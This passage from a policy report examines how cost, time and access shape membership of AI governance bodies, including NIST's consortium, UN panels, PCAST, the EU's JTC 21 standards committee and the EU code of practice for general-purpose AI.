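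Only organisations can join the consortium. NIST expects them to contribute technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, and space for workshops. At the launch in 2024, VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that members also had to pay $1,000 a year. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, do not mention a fee, so it is unclear whether NIST still charges one. A $1,000 fee is less than three days of a policy specialist's time at the €400 daily rate used earlier, so the staff time that members contribute probably costs them far more.

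The consortium's limits on publicity could matter more to a campaign group than the fee. Members may describe their role only in a paragraph that NIST has written, and must send NIST drafts of articles for clearance (presumably only articles about the consortium). A company loses little by agreeing to this. But as Schattschneider argued, the weaker side in a dispute often gains by drawing in the public, and members give up some of their freedom to do that.

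The member list that NIST updated in October 2026 has 190 entries, including a few universities that appear twice. Sorting them by name gives roughly this mix:

| Type of member | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, trade associations, law firms and consultancies | About 110 | 58% |
| Universities and their institutes | 44 | 23% |
| Safety-focused organisations | 9 | 5% |
| Rights and equality groups | 6 | 3% |
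| Other non-profits, research institutes and public bodies | About 20 | 11% |

The nine safety-focused organisations include METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the Center for AI Safety. The six rights and equality groups include the Center for Democracy and Technology, the World Privacy Forum and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Someone else might classify some organisations differently, but business would still have more than half of the entries.

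Safety-focused organisations probably have an advantage over rights groups here because the consortium asks for technical skills and several safety-focused organisations test models professionally. Bouwen's account of access would suggest the same.

NIST now selects new members on a first-come, first-served basis from organisations that submit complete letters and pass its screening. This leaves officials little room to favour business, so most of the imbalance among new members should come from who applies. The evidence is weaker for older members, who joined under the first call, because more than half of the organisations that sent the 600 letters did not become members, and NIST has not published a breakdown of who they were or why they dropped out.

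The list of members has also shrunk, by about a third if the earlier figure of 280 is right. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST (2026) required them to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. Some may have refused, and others may not have finished the paperwork.

### The United Nations

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed 39 people from 33 countries to the High-level Advisory Body on AI. They served as individuals and included executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, as well as academics, government officials and people from civil society. Their work ended with the publication of their final report in September 2024.

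One of their recommendations was an international scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite opposition from the United States.

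No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, so the 40 must come from at least 20 countries. This caps any one country at 5% of the seats, the same share as the limit of three in 60 for EU countries on the Commission's Scientific Panel. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

The General Assembly's long-standing principle is that members of UN bodies receive travel and living costs but no fee, unless the Assembly decides otherwise. In 2002 it cut the payments to members of several expert bodies, including the International Law Commission, to one dollar a year. If the usual principle applies to the Scientific Panel, its members will receive only travel and living costs.

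Travel money helps most when a researcher's institution could not afford a flight to New York or Geneva. It doesn't compensate members for the days they spend drafting, which are harder to spare for someone with a heavy teaching load and no research assistants. The nationality limit doesn't solve this either, because someone from a low-income country may work at a wealthy American university. The limit on affiliations stops any one employer from taking many seats, but it doesn't stop wealthy employers from doing so as a group.

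The UN had about 65 candidates for each seat, compared with about four for each seat on the EU's Advisory Forum, so it evidently had no shortage of experts willing to serve on those terms. We can't tell from the total whether the 2,600 candidates included the people who would find it hardest to give the time.

### When an official picks the members

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, named the AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025 to help prepare a new national strategy. Its members came mainly from companies, investment firms and universities, and had about 30 days to gather ideas and report. Civil-society groups and academics objected that the task force leaned towards industry and that the government had allowed too little time. Some organised their own "People's Consultation on AI".

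The short deadline made it harder to take part. Ten days of work is about 4.5% of one specialist's year, but nearly half of their working time if it all falls in one month. A team of 50 would lose about 1% of its month. The task force did include Sam Ramadori from LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, so the complaint about balance was mostly over the representation of groups concerned with rights, work and other social effects.

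The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a clearer case of political choice. It advises the White House on science and technology generally, but David Sacks, one of its two co-chairs, said its recommendations would help America win in AI. Trump re-established it in January 2025 for two years, with up to 24 members from outside the federal government, all of whom the president chooses (Holland & Knight, 2025). It will end on 23 January 2027 unless he extends it.

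*President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (White House, 2026), published on 25 March, lists the first 13 members. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) compares them with earlier councils. Of the 15 people who served during Trump's first term, eight were university scientists, two were chief executives, and the rest were heads of research or chief technology officers. The 2026 list has one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis. Most of the other 12 are current or former chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is also a member.

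University scientists went from 53% of the council to 8%. Pay can't explain the change, because members were unpaid both before and after it. Under the 2025 White House order, they serve "without any compensation", apart from travel expenses.

The mix could still change. Scientific American quoted the science policy specialist Kenny Evans as saying that Trump could appoint up to 11 more people. If all 11 were university scientists, they would hold half of the seats, close to their share in the first term. The article also quoted the biologist Vaughan Cooper, who complained that the council had no biologists.

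When an official fills a body by invitation, a fee can affect who serves only if some of the people invited would otherwise have to refuse. A fee of $500 a day would make no difference to Zuckerberg, but it might to small organisations, since the Commission has reported that civil-society groups sometimes turn down direct invitations.

Money can still influence who is invited, because officials are more likely to think of people they already know. A company that meets them regularly has an advantage over an NGO that doesn't, and paying committee members doesn't change that, because the fee comes after the invitation.

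Governments can also remove advisers for political reasons. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the US government has dismissed hundreds of its volunteer expert advisers since Trump returned to office. One committee at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buying, had started work around October 2024 on how the government could use AI responsibly. On 25 February 2025 its members received an email saying that the administration was shutting it down. Paying the members would probably not have saved the committee, and their pay would have been another cost for the administration to cut.

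## Who can afford to help write AI standards?

A committee of outside experts is drafting technical standards that will largely settle what parts of the AI Act require, whereas advisory bodies can only make recommendations about it. Taking part in the drafting costs more than an ordinary unpaid advisory seat, because an organisation usually has to pay a membership fee as well as its expert's salary and travel. Large companies can afford this in several countries. The EU gives regular grants to four organisations, which represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms, but other public-interest groups are not guaranteed any support.

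### Why a technical standard can matter as much as the law

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as many of those used in education and at work, but it leaves much of the detail open. For example, providers must reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, which the Act doesn't define. The detail should come from harmonised standards, technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards bodies.

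Once the European Commission approves a harmonised standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. As the Commission noted in its request for the AI standards, a system that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Officials call this the presumption of conformity.

A company may prove that it complies without following a harmonised standard. But the European Ombudsman pointed out in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following one can in practice be the only way to prove compliance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that these standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

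Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men. A standard could set a maximum gap, or it could require only that the provider measure the gap, take certain steps to reduce it and record the result. Companies would probably find the second option cheaper, but a tool could then meet the standard and still discriminate. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, gave this warning about bias in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory.

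The AI standards are the first harmonised standards to deal explicitly with fundamental rights. Earlier ones dealt mainly with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about rights. Engineers can say how to measure a gap between men and women, but deciding how large a gap society should tolerate is a political question.

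### How an expert joins the committee

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, to work on AI. The Commission sent them a formal request for AI standards in May 2023 and replaced it with an amended one in 2025.

An organisation normally joins JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, through its national standards body. It pays the membership fee, then asks to join the national AI committee, called a "mirror committee" because it follows the European one. The national body can then appoint the organisation's expert to JTC 21. Outside groups have different ways to contribute at each stage of a standard.

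| Stage | Who is responsible | How an outside group can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Through the AI Act's Advisory Forum, or as one of the four funded organisations, which the Commission consults directly |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | By joining a national body, or as one of the four funded organisations |
| Public enquiry | CEN and CENELEC, through their national members | By commenting on the finished draft |
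| Final vote | National standards bodies | By persuading a national committee |
| Approval | The Commission | No formal role, though governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards |

The Forum could not play this role for the existing AI standards, because the Commission issued both requests before it appointed the Forum's members.

The public enquiry is the cheapest way to take part, since nobody has to join anything or attend meetings. But by then the experts have settled the structure of the standard and most of its wording. If a consumer group wants a limit on discrimination and the draft contains only a list of procedures, the group would be asking the committee to start again on that point.

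### What it costs to take part

Members of the Commission's expert groups can often claim their travel costs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, experts on JTC 21 or their employers typically pay for travel and hotels themselves. There is also a membership fee, though it would be negligible for a multinational.

Time is probably the largest cost. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told the campaigners that attending the meetings and compiling her side's comments was a full-time job. A working year of 220 days would cost €88,000 at the €400 a day used earlier for a policy specialist, 11 times as much as the hypothetical 20-day seat. Even one day a week would cost €17,600 a year.

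The work also lasts for years. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but by February 2026, more than four and a half years after JTC 21 began, it had not approved any. An organisation that gave one day a week throughout that period would have spent about €82,000 on staff time, not counting fees or travel. An NGO on short grants might have to raise that money in several rounds, with no finished standard to show its funders.

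Newcomers also need time to learn the procedures. An expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents, while some other participants had been doing standards work for 20 years.

Some of the work takes place outside Europe, which adds to the cost. CEN and CENELEC often adopt standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and more than a third of the AI standards in preparation in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to attend the international meetings. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that a group would need twice the resources to cover both the European and international work.

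The quality-management standard shows why a group might want to be on both the international and European committees. Some participants wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. But the European Commission found that it couldn't serve as the European standard because it defined risk as risk to the organisation using the standard, while the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. According to an expert who sat on both committees, nobody had challenged the definition at the international level until the question came up in the European committee, JTC 21. The dispute delayed the European standard by more than a year, and everyone involved had to pay for the extra time.

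Large companies can also have more than one place. A firm with offices in several EU countries can join the national body in each of them, while a charity that works in one country can join only one. Other participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that some firms hired consultants to represent them in countries where they had no office. One anonymous expert said that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions in a meeting, and that they all turned out to have the same line manager.

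Companies have also helped pay for the committee's meetings. Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, the European Commission said that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university had hosted the meeting after Dublin. Sponsorship doesn't prove that a company influenced any text, but few NGOs could afford it.

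### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else attended a meeting and whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources, and found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee.

| Employer | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
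| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together had 78 people on the committee, or 55% of its members. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. The Chinese company Huawei also had four.

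There were six business representatives for each person from civil society, or about four if consultants don't count as business. So JTC 21 appears to lean towards business much more than the EU's Transparency Register does, and about as much as the ten prominent expert groups that the same campaigners examined in 2017.

Most people in the sample advertise their role, and they may differ from other members. Consultants have an obvious reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, because they can sell advice on the standards they are helping to write. If they advertise their role more than others do, the 17% is too high, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of member were more likely to do so. The campaigners could not confirm everyone's membership, but several people involved in the committee thought the list looked accurate.

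The Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, including all 143 people on the list, 57 would be missing from it. Business would have 39% of the members if none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and about 68% if all of them did. Civil society's share could be between 7% and 35%. These extremes are very unlikely, but the count isn't enough to establish that business has a majority.

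### Two official answers about who is in the majority

In January 2025, the European Commission replied to the campaigners' figures and acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. It said this was partly because technical standards need technical knowledge from industry. It also said that far more experts on consumers, workers and fundamental rights were taking part than in the work on other product-safety laws.

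A year later it gave a different account. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two statements may differ because membership changed between them, or because they used different labels. A self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire, while the campaigners would have counted the same person as a consultant and grouped them with business. In the campaigners' sample, 89 of the 143 people, or 62%, did not work directly for a company. Counting the 24 consultants as business lowers that share to 45%. Whether business had a majority in the sample therefore depends on how the consultants are classified, and their clients are unknown.

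The full questionnaire results might answer the question, but only participants and some officials can access the online platform that holds them. The Commission's summary doesn't give the number of respondents or define "independent". It also combines four groups with different interests. Ministry officials and digital-rights campaigners both count towards the "more than half", so civil society's own share is unclear and could still be close to 9%.

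The Commission has no better figures of its own. The membership list it can see gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer, so the Commission can't use it to check whether one company has experts from several countries.

### Who decides how each country votes

JTC 21's experts draft the standards, but the national bodies vote on them, so the membership of the national committees may matter as much as that of JTC 21. Some countries publish their committees' membership. Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that the corporate share was 56% in France, 58% in the Netherlands and 50% in the United Kingdom, which still takes part in European standards work.

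Civil society has even less representation on the national committees than on JTC 21. It made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members in the UK, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. On the 52-member Dutch committee, branches of the electronics company Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

One likely reason is that EU money mostly supports organisations that work at European level. To influence every vote, a consumer group would need a member on each national committee, and would have to find volunteers or money in each country. Companies with offices across Europe already have staff in many of these countries.

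National committees don't seem to turn many applicants away, although there are no published records of applications. If anyone who pays the fee can usually join, most of the imbalance must arise earlier, when organisations decide whether to apply. That would make standards work a clearer example of cost keeping groups out than the Commission's expert groups, where officials choose the members. But some NGOs may stay away because they have never heard of the committee or see standards as a matter for engineers, and a lower fee wouldn't bring them in.

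### What the EU pays for

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation requires standards bodies to encourage the participation of small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The EU funds one organisation for each, and people in the field call them "Annex III organisations", after the part of the regulation that sets the conditions for funding. The European Commission told the Ombudsman the size of their average yearly grants and what each organisation does on AI.

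| Organisation | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but is less active |
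| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and is active in several working groups |

The four grants add up to about €4.2 million a year, but they cover all standardisation work, not only AI. The total would pay for about 48 full-time specialists at €88,000 each if the organisations spent it on nothing else. ETUC's grant would pay for about four, who would have to cover every kind of product and workplace standard that affects workers.

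The size of an organisation's grant doesn't predict how active it is on AI. ECOS receives more than twice as much as ETUC but does less in JTC 21, presumably because other standards matter more to the environment. Giving the four organisations more money might therefore not lead to more work on AI unless the EU tied the money to that purpose.

SBS receives the largest grant, 39% of the total, although it represents businesses. It can argue against rules that only a large company could afford to follow, and it proposed the inclusiveness task group with ETUC. But small AI firms also have to pay for meeting strict requirements, so their interests will sometimes differ from those of the people affected by AI systems. The consumer, environmental and union organisations share the rest, about €2.6 million.

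None of the four has a general mandate for fundamental rights. Unions can raise discrimination at work, and ANEC can raise unfair treatment of customers, but nobody receives a standing grant to speak for asylum seekers, benefit claimants or people the police identify by face recognition. The EU chose the four categories in 2012, when harmonised standards were mostly about product safety. Three other bodies that the Commission describes as active in JTC 21 are closer to these subjects: 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

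Some money is available outside the four grants. The Commission has funded projects to recruit experts from civil society, universities and small firms, and the EU-funded scheme StandICT.eu pays individual experts who need support. Groups have to apply for this kind of funding, and it may end before the standard is finished.

In an evaluation published in June 2025, the Commission concluded that EU funding offset most of what the four organisations spent on standards work, but that they still struggled with the length of the process, the cost of participating and a shortage of people with the right skills. If an organisation can afford only one expert, the EU can cover that entire cost and the organisation still can't follow five working groups at once.

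The funded organisations also have no vote. They can argue for a change during drafting, but the national bodies can reject it.

### The inclusiveness task group

JTC 21 set up its task group on inclusiveness in January 2023. A representative of ETUC has chaired it from the start, and it later appointed a co-chair from ANEC. It meets monthly, and its regular participants include SBS, some civil society organisations, a few companies and the Commission. After the questionnaire, it proposed several measures to make the process more inclusive. The measures and the questionnaire results are on the same closed platform.

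Its most visible product is a newsletter for people outside the committee, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. It covers new EU laws, consultations and progress on the standards. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explained that confidentiality rules apply to all unfinished standards, so readers who want details have to ask their national body. A small charity can learn from the newsletter that a standard on risk management exists, but it probably has to join, or wait for the public enquiry, to find out whether the draft would affect the people it represents.

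### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of the AI standards. It wanted rules like those for expert groups, under which the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would name their clients, minutes and working documents would be public, and the membership would be better balanced. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK).

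The European Commission (2026) rejected the comparison with expert groups. It argued that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same rule would exclude AI companies from the committee and deprive it of their expertise. The objection is weak because the Commission applies that rule to independent individuals, while companies join expert groups openly as Type C members. JTC 21 could likewise publish its experts' employers without excluding anybody.

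The Commission had a better argument for withholding the documents. CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards, and publishing the drafts could reduce their sales. The Commission also argued that the Court's 2024 ruling on public access covers standards only once the Official Journal refers to them, and therefore doesn't cover drafts or minutes. But the commercial argument hardly applies to a list of employers, because publishing the list wouldn't give anyone a substitute for buying a standard.

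By April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, considered that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and what it had done to make it inclusive. But in a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

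The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the content of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still asked it to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, judging by the title of a news item published two days later (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

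The Ombudsman judged the Commission's conduct, and her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private. A finding of no maladministration therefore doesn't mean that JTC 21 is balanced. The Commission can encourage NGOs to take part and fund some of them, and still approve standards from a committee where NGOs make up about a tenth of the members.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one, a move Adach (2026) welcomed in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the technology policy group OpenForum Europe. When Parliament and the Council negotiate the proposal, they could add fundamental rights to the interests that receive standing grants. They could also require standards bodies to publish their experts' employers, which would cost very little and would let people see whether the grants were changing who takes part.

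## Once they have a seat, can members with few resources take an equal part?

Members with few resources tend to contribute less than business members, even on an advisory body with a fairly balanced membership. A membership list can't show whether the advice would have been different without a particular member, and researchers have seldom studied the meetings to find out.

Some evidence comes from interviews with members of the councils that advise the EU's banking and insurance authorities, and from the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2024 and 2025. In both cases, organisations with few staff struggled to keep up. They also lacked technical knowledge or access to the people writing the text, and paying them would have done little to fix either problem.

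### Thirteen members of the financial councils

The EU's banking authority and its insurance and pensions authority draft technical rules that apply directly in every EU country. Three councils advise them, one each for banking, insurance and workplace pensions. By law, five of the 30 members of each council had to be independent academics. Each authority had to choose the rest in balanced proportions from financial firms, employees, consumers, other users of financial services and small businesses. An authority that rejects a council's advice has to explain why, which the Commission does not routinely do for its expert groups.

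These rules seem to have improved the mix of members, since Arras and Beyers found that non-business interests made up a much larger share of both authorities' committees than of their open consultations.

*Understanding bias better* (Redert and Bursens, 2024) examines what happened after members took their seats. The researchers interviewed 13 people in February and March 2020, near the end of a two-year term, when members knew how the councils worked and those who were leaving could speak more freely. Four represented consumers, five were academics, two came from business, and two represented employees, employers or users of financial services.

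The researchers argued that a council works in a balanced way only if its members are willing to change their position in response to a good argument, instead of simply bargaining for their own side, and are about equally able to contribute. The interviews suggest that the councils largely met the first condition but not the second.

| What members reported | Number out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Discussions aimed mainly at consensus or compromise | 11 |
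| Members defended their own interests in meetings | 11 |
| Discussions were technical or relied on expertise | 10 |
| Members sometimes could not agree | 9 |
| Lack of money made it harder to contribute | 9 |
| Staff support varied a great deal between members | 8 |
| Members actively lobbied during meetings | 6 |

Members could look for a compromise and still defend their employers, and some said a discussion had changed their minds. When they couldn't agree, a few members could add a minority opinion to the report. This lets a consumer representative put an objection on record, but the majority then doesn't have to win that person over.

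### Who writes the first version

Business members had their greatest advantage in the working groups, which drafted the advice before the full council discussed it. Any member could join one, but the work was unpaid, took a lot of time and sometimes needed lawyers, so business members, who had legal teams or assistants, often took the lead. Other members had to pick a few subjects and mostly reacted to what business members had written.

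The first draft of a document determines much of its final content, as it does with technical standards. A consumer representative who dislikes three paragraphs has to persuade the meeting to change each of them.

Non-business members could claim travel and hotel costs for full council meetings, but not for working groups, round tables and presentations. Some felt they were missing important discussions. Redert reports in *The difficult role of consumer groups in the shaping of financial regulation*, a blog post on the project's early findings, that some members never spoke during their term.

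Redert also quoted a member whose organisation had an annual budget of €240,000 and who sat next to the representative of an association with almost €10 trillion in combined assets. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the trillions are investments, not a lobbying budget. Still, €240,000 would pay for fewer than three full-time specialists at €400 a day, even if the organisation had no other expenses.

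### Information that a fee would not buy

Members generally agreed that everyone on the councils was suitably qualified. But the discussions often required information that only the regulated companies and the authority had. For example, members might discuss which percentages insurers should use to value their liabilities. An insurer's representative works with such figures or can ask a colleague who does. A consumer representative could spend ten paid days reading and still not know how a change would affect a particular insurer, because the insurer may never share the data.

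Money would help with part of the problem. Several non-business members said they couldn't afford their own research and had to rely on ideological arguments, which carried less weight. A research budget might give them some evidence, but the authority would probably also have to share the industry's data with them.

The rules on who gets a seat can also widen the gap in expertise. An academic compared selecting members to a sudoku, because the authority had to balance expertise, type of interest, nationality and gender. Sometimes it had to accept less expertise to get the right nationality or gender.

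Members had a more equal chance to contribute on some subjects. On pensions, for example, the councils needed to know how a rule would affect ordinary people as well as how the industry worked. The same may be true of AI subjects where users' complaints matter as much as technical tests.

### How much 13 interviews can show

The three councils had 90 seats in total, and Redert and Bursens did not claim that their 13 interviewees were representative. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, nine out of 13 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The researchers could not observe the meetings, so they relied on members' memories and opinions. A consumer representative who blames a lack of money might be excusing a weak argument or hoping for a grant.

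The interviewees' affiliations make that explanation less convincing, because some of them said things that are hard to admit from their position. One of the two business members was among those who said business was the most active and the others mainly reacted. Two members from the consumer side described their own side as somewhat amateurish.

The study also did not compare the councils' final advice with what each side had wanted. It is reasonable evidence that business members did more of the work, but only indirect evidence that they got more of what they wanted.

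### How the EU drafted its AI code

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice sets out how developers can meet these requirements. It is voluntary and meant to help companies comply while the standards bodies work on technical standards (Torchio and Goodgeri, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, 2025).

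Like members of an advisory body, the participants could comment on the text but not decide it, although they did not form such a body in the strict sense. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code and chair four working groups. It had first planned to draft the code behind closed doors and opened the process after criticism, according to the legal scholar Martin Ebers in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

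Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, reported that more than 1,000 stakeholders asked to help draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and that the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. The campaigners interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobbying papers. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) puts the number of participants at about 1,000, but that figure includes government representatives and observers and probably counts individuals rather than organisations.

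The AI Office therefore left few organisations outside, and they could take part online. The difficulty for small organisations was keeping up.

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Time allowed | General responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days | 354 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas | About 229 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days | About 158 |

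The fall in responses looks like exhaustion, though the totals are not fully comparable because the Commission also used separate forms for particular working groups on the later drafts. It is also unclear who stopped responding. Companies complained about the timetable too. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, objected that ten days, a figure that presumably counts only working days, was very little time to comment on the first draft.

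Working-group meetings made the timetable tighter. The first round began on Monday 18 November, one full working day after the first draft came out. In January the AI Office planned five meetings from Monday to Friday of one week, with written comments due on the Wednesday. Organisations therefore had to send comments on governance and copyright before the Thursday and Friday meetings on those subjects.

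Suppose a specialist needs one day to read a draft, two to write comments and half a day for each of five meetings. That is five and a half days, or €2,200 at €400 a day. Three rounds would cost €6,600, less than the €8,000 for a 20-day advisory seat. But in the first round, this work had to fit into about ten working days.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, civil-society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Even with more money, few could have found another specialist for two weeks in November.

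Delays caused similar problems. The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it arrived about three weeks late and, according to participants, without warning. An NGO that had kept its one specialist free in February would have had to do so again in March.

### What participants could do in the meetings

Participants had to submit their questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and could vote for other people's. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though some participants told the campaigners it sometimes avoided controversial ones. They also said they couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline came before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

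The European Commission described the November meetings more favourably, saying participants could give verbal feedback and ask the chairs questions. Both accounts could be accurate if only people with speaking slots gave verbal feedback.

Participants also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. A vote on questions favours groups that can coordinate, which would have been easier for companies with a shared trade association.

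### Separate workshops for model providers

The companies that develop the models, known as providers, could use all these channels and also attend separate workshops with the working-group chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. They made up nearly half of the list, so it probably had just over 30 organisations. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops.

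The Commission said it would share the minutes with everyone, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it had not. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were possible.

The AI Office separated providers from everyone else, not business from civil society. Writers, publishers, small firms and European companies that do not develop such models were also outside the workshops. A publisher with money and lawyers could write better comments than a small charity, but it had no more access to the chairs.

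Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission at a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Model developers were outnumbered, making up 30 of the 400 organisations, or about 8%. Civil society was also a small minority. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* puts its share of participants at 11% and industry's at nearly half, but gives no source for either figure.

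Being outnumbered mattered less to providers than it would in a committee that votes on its advice, because participants could vote on which questions to ask but the chairs decided the text. Providers had a smaller share of the votes on Slido, but a much better chance of explaining their position to the chairs.

The case for separate workshops is partly legal. The AI Act gives providers a leading role in drawing up codes of practice and other stakeholders a supporting one (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Before drafting began, the technology trade association CCIA asked the Commission to reflect this difference in how far each group could participate (*The AIA Code of Practice*, 2024). Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers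 direct access.

The chairs also had good practical reasons to meet providers separately, since providers had technical information the chairs needed, as in Bouwen's account of access, and would have to follow the code. Those reasons don't explain why other participants reportedly never saw the minutes, or why civil-society groups didn't get a workshop until the last public draft.

Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops for providers.

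After the comment period on the third draft closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final version in private until July. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that during the last stage the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Their opinion article did not say how they knew this. If they were right, those companies could comment for more than three months on a text that other participants could not see.

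### Whose comments changed the code?

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the companies' lobbying papers with successive drafts. The second draft listed risks that providers had to assess and reduce, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, which safety-focused organisations also worry about. It also had a list of risks that were optional for providers to address. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the chairs to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the third draft did so.

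The copyright rules also became looser, going from requiring "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others to requiring reasonable efforts to get adequate information about them.

The changes match what the companies requested, and the identical wording suggests that the two had coordinated. But the chairs might have made the changes for other reasons. The companies argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act, a legal objection that someone with no stake in the code could share. Ebers made a similar argument about the third draft, objecting to its requirement for outside experts to assess the riskiest models before release. The chairs had also not accepted every objection from industry, since that requirement was still there.

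No independent study seems to have traced whose comments changed the text. Torchio and Goodgeri analysed how the code developed, but comparing drafts can only show what changed. A better test would be to sort the written comments by author, identify what each author asked for, and check how often the next draft included it. This would still miss requests that companies made in workshops or private meetings. The analysis would also need to distinguish changes that only companies wanted from those that NGOs or governments also supported.

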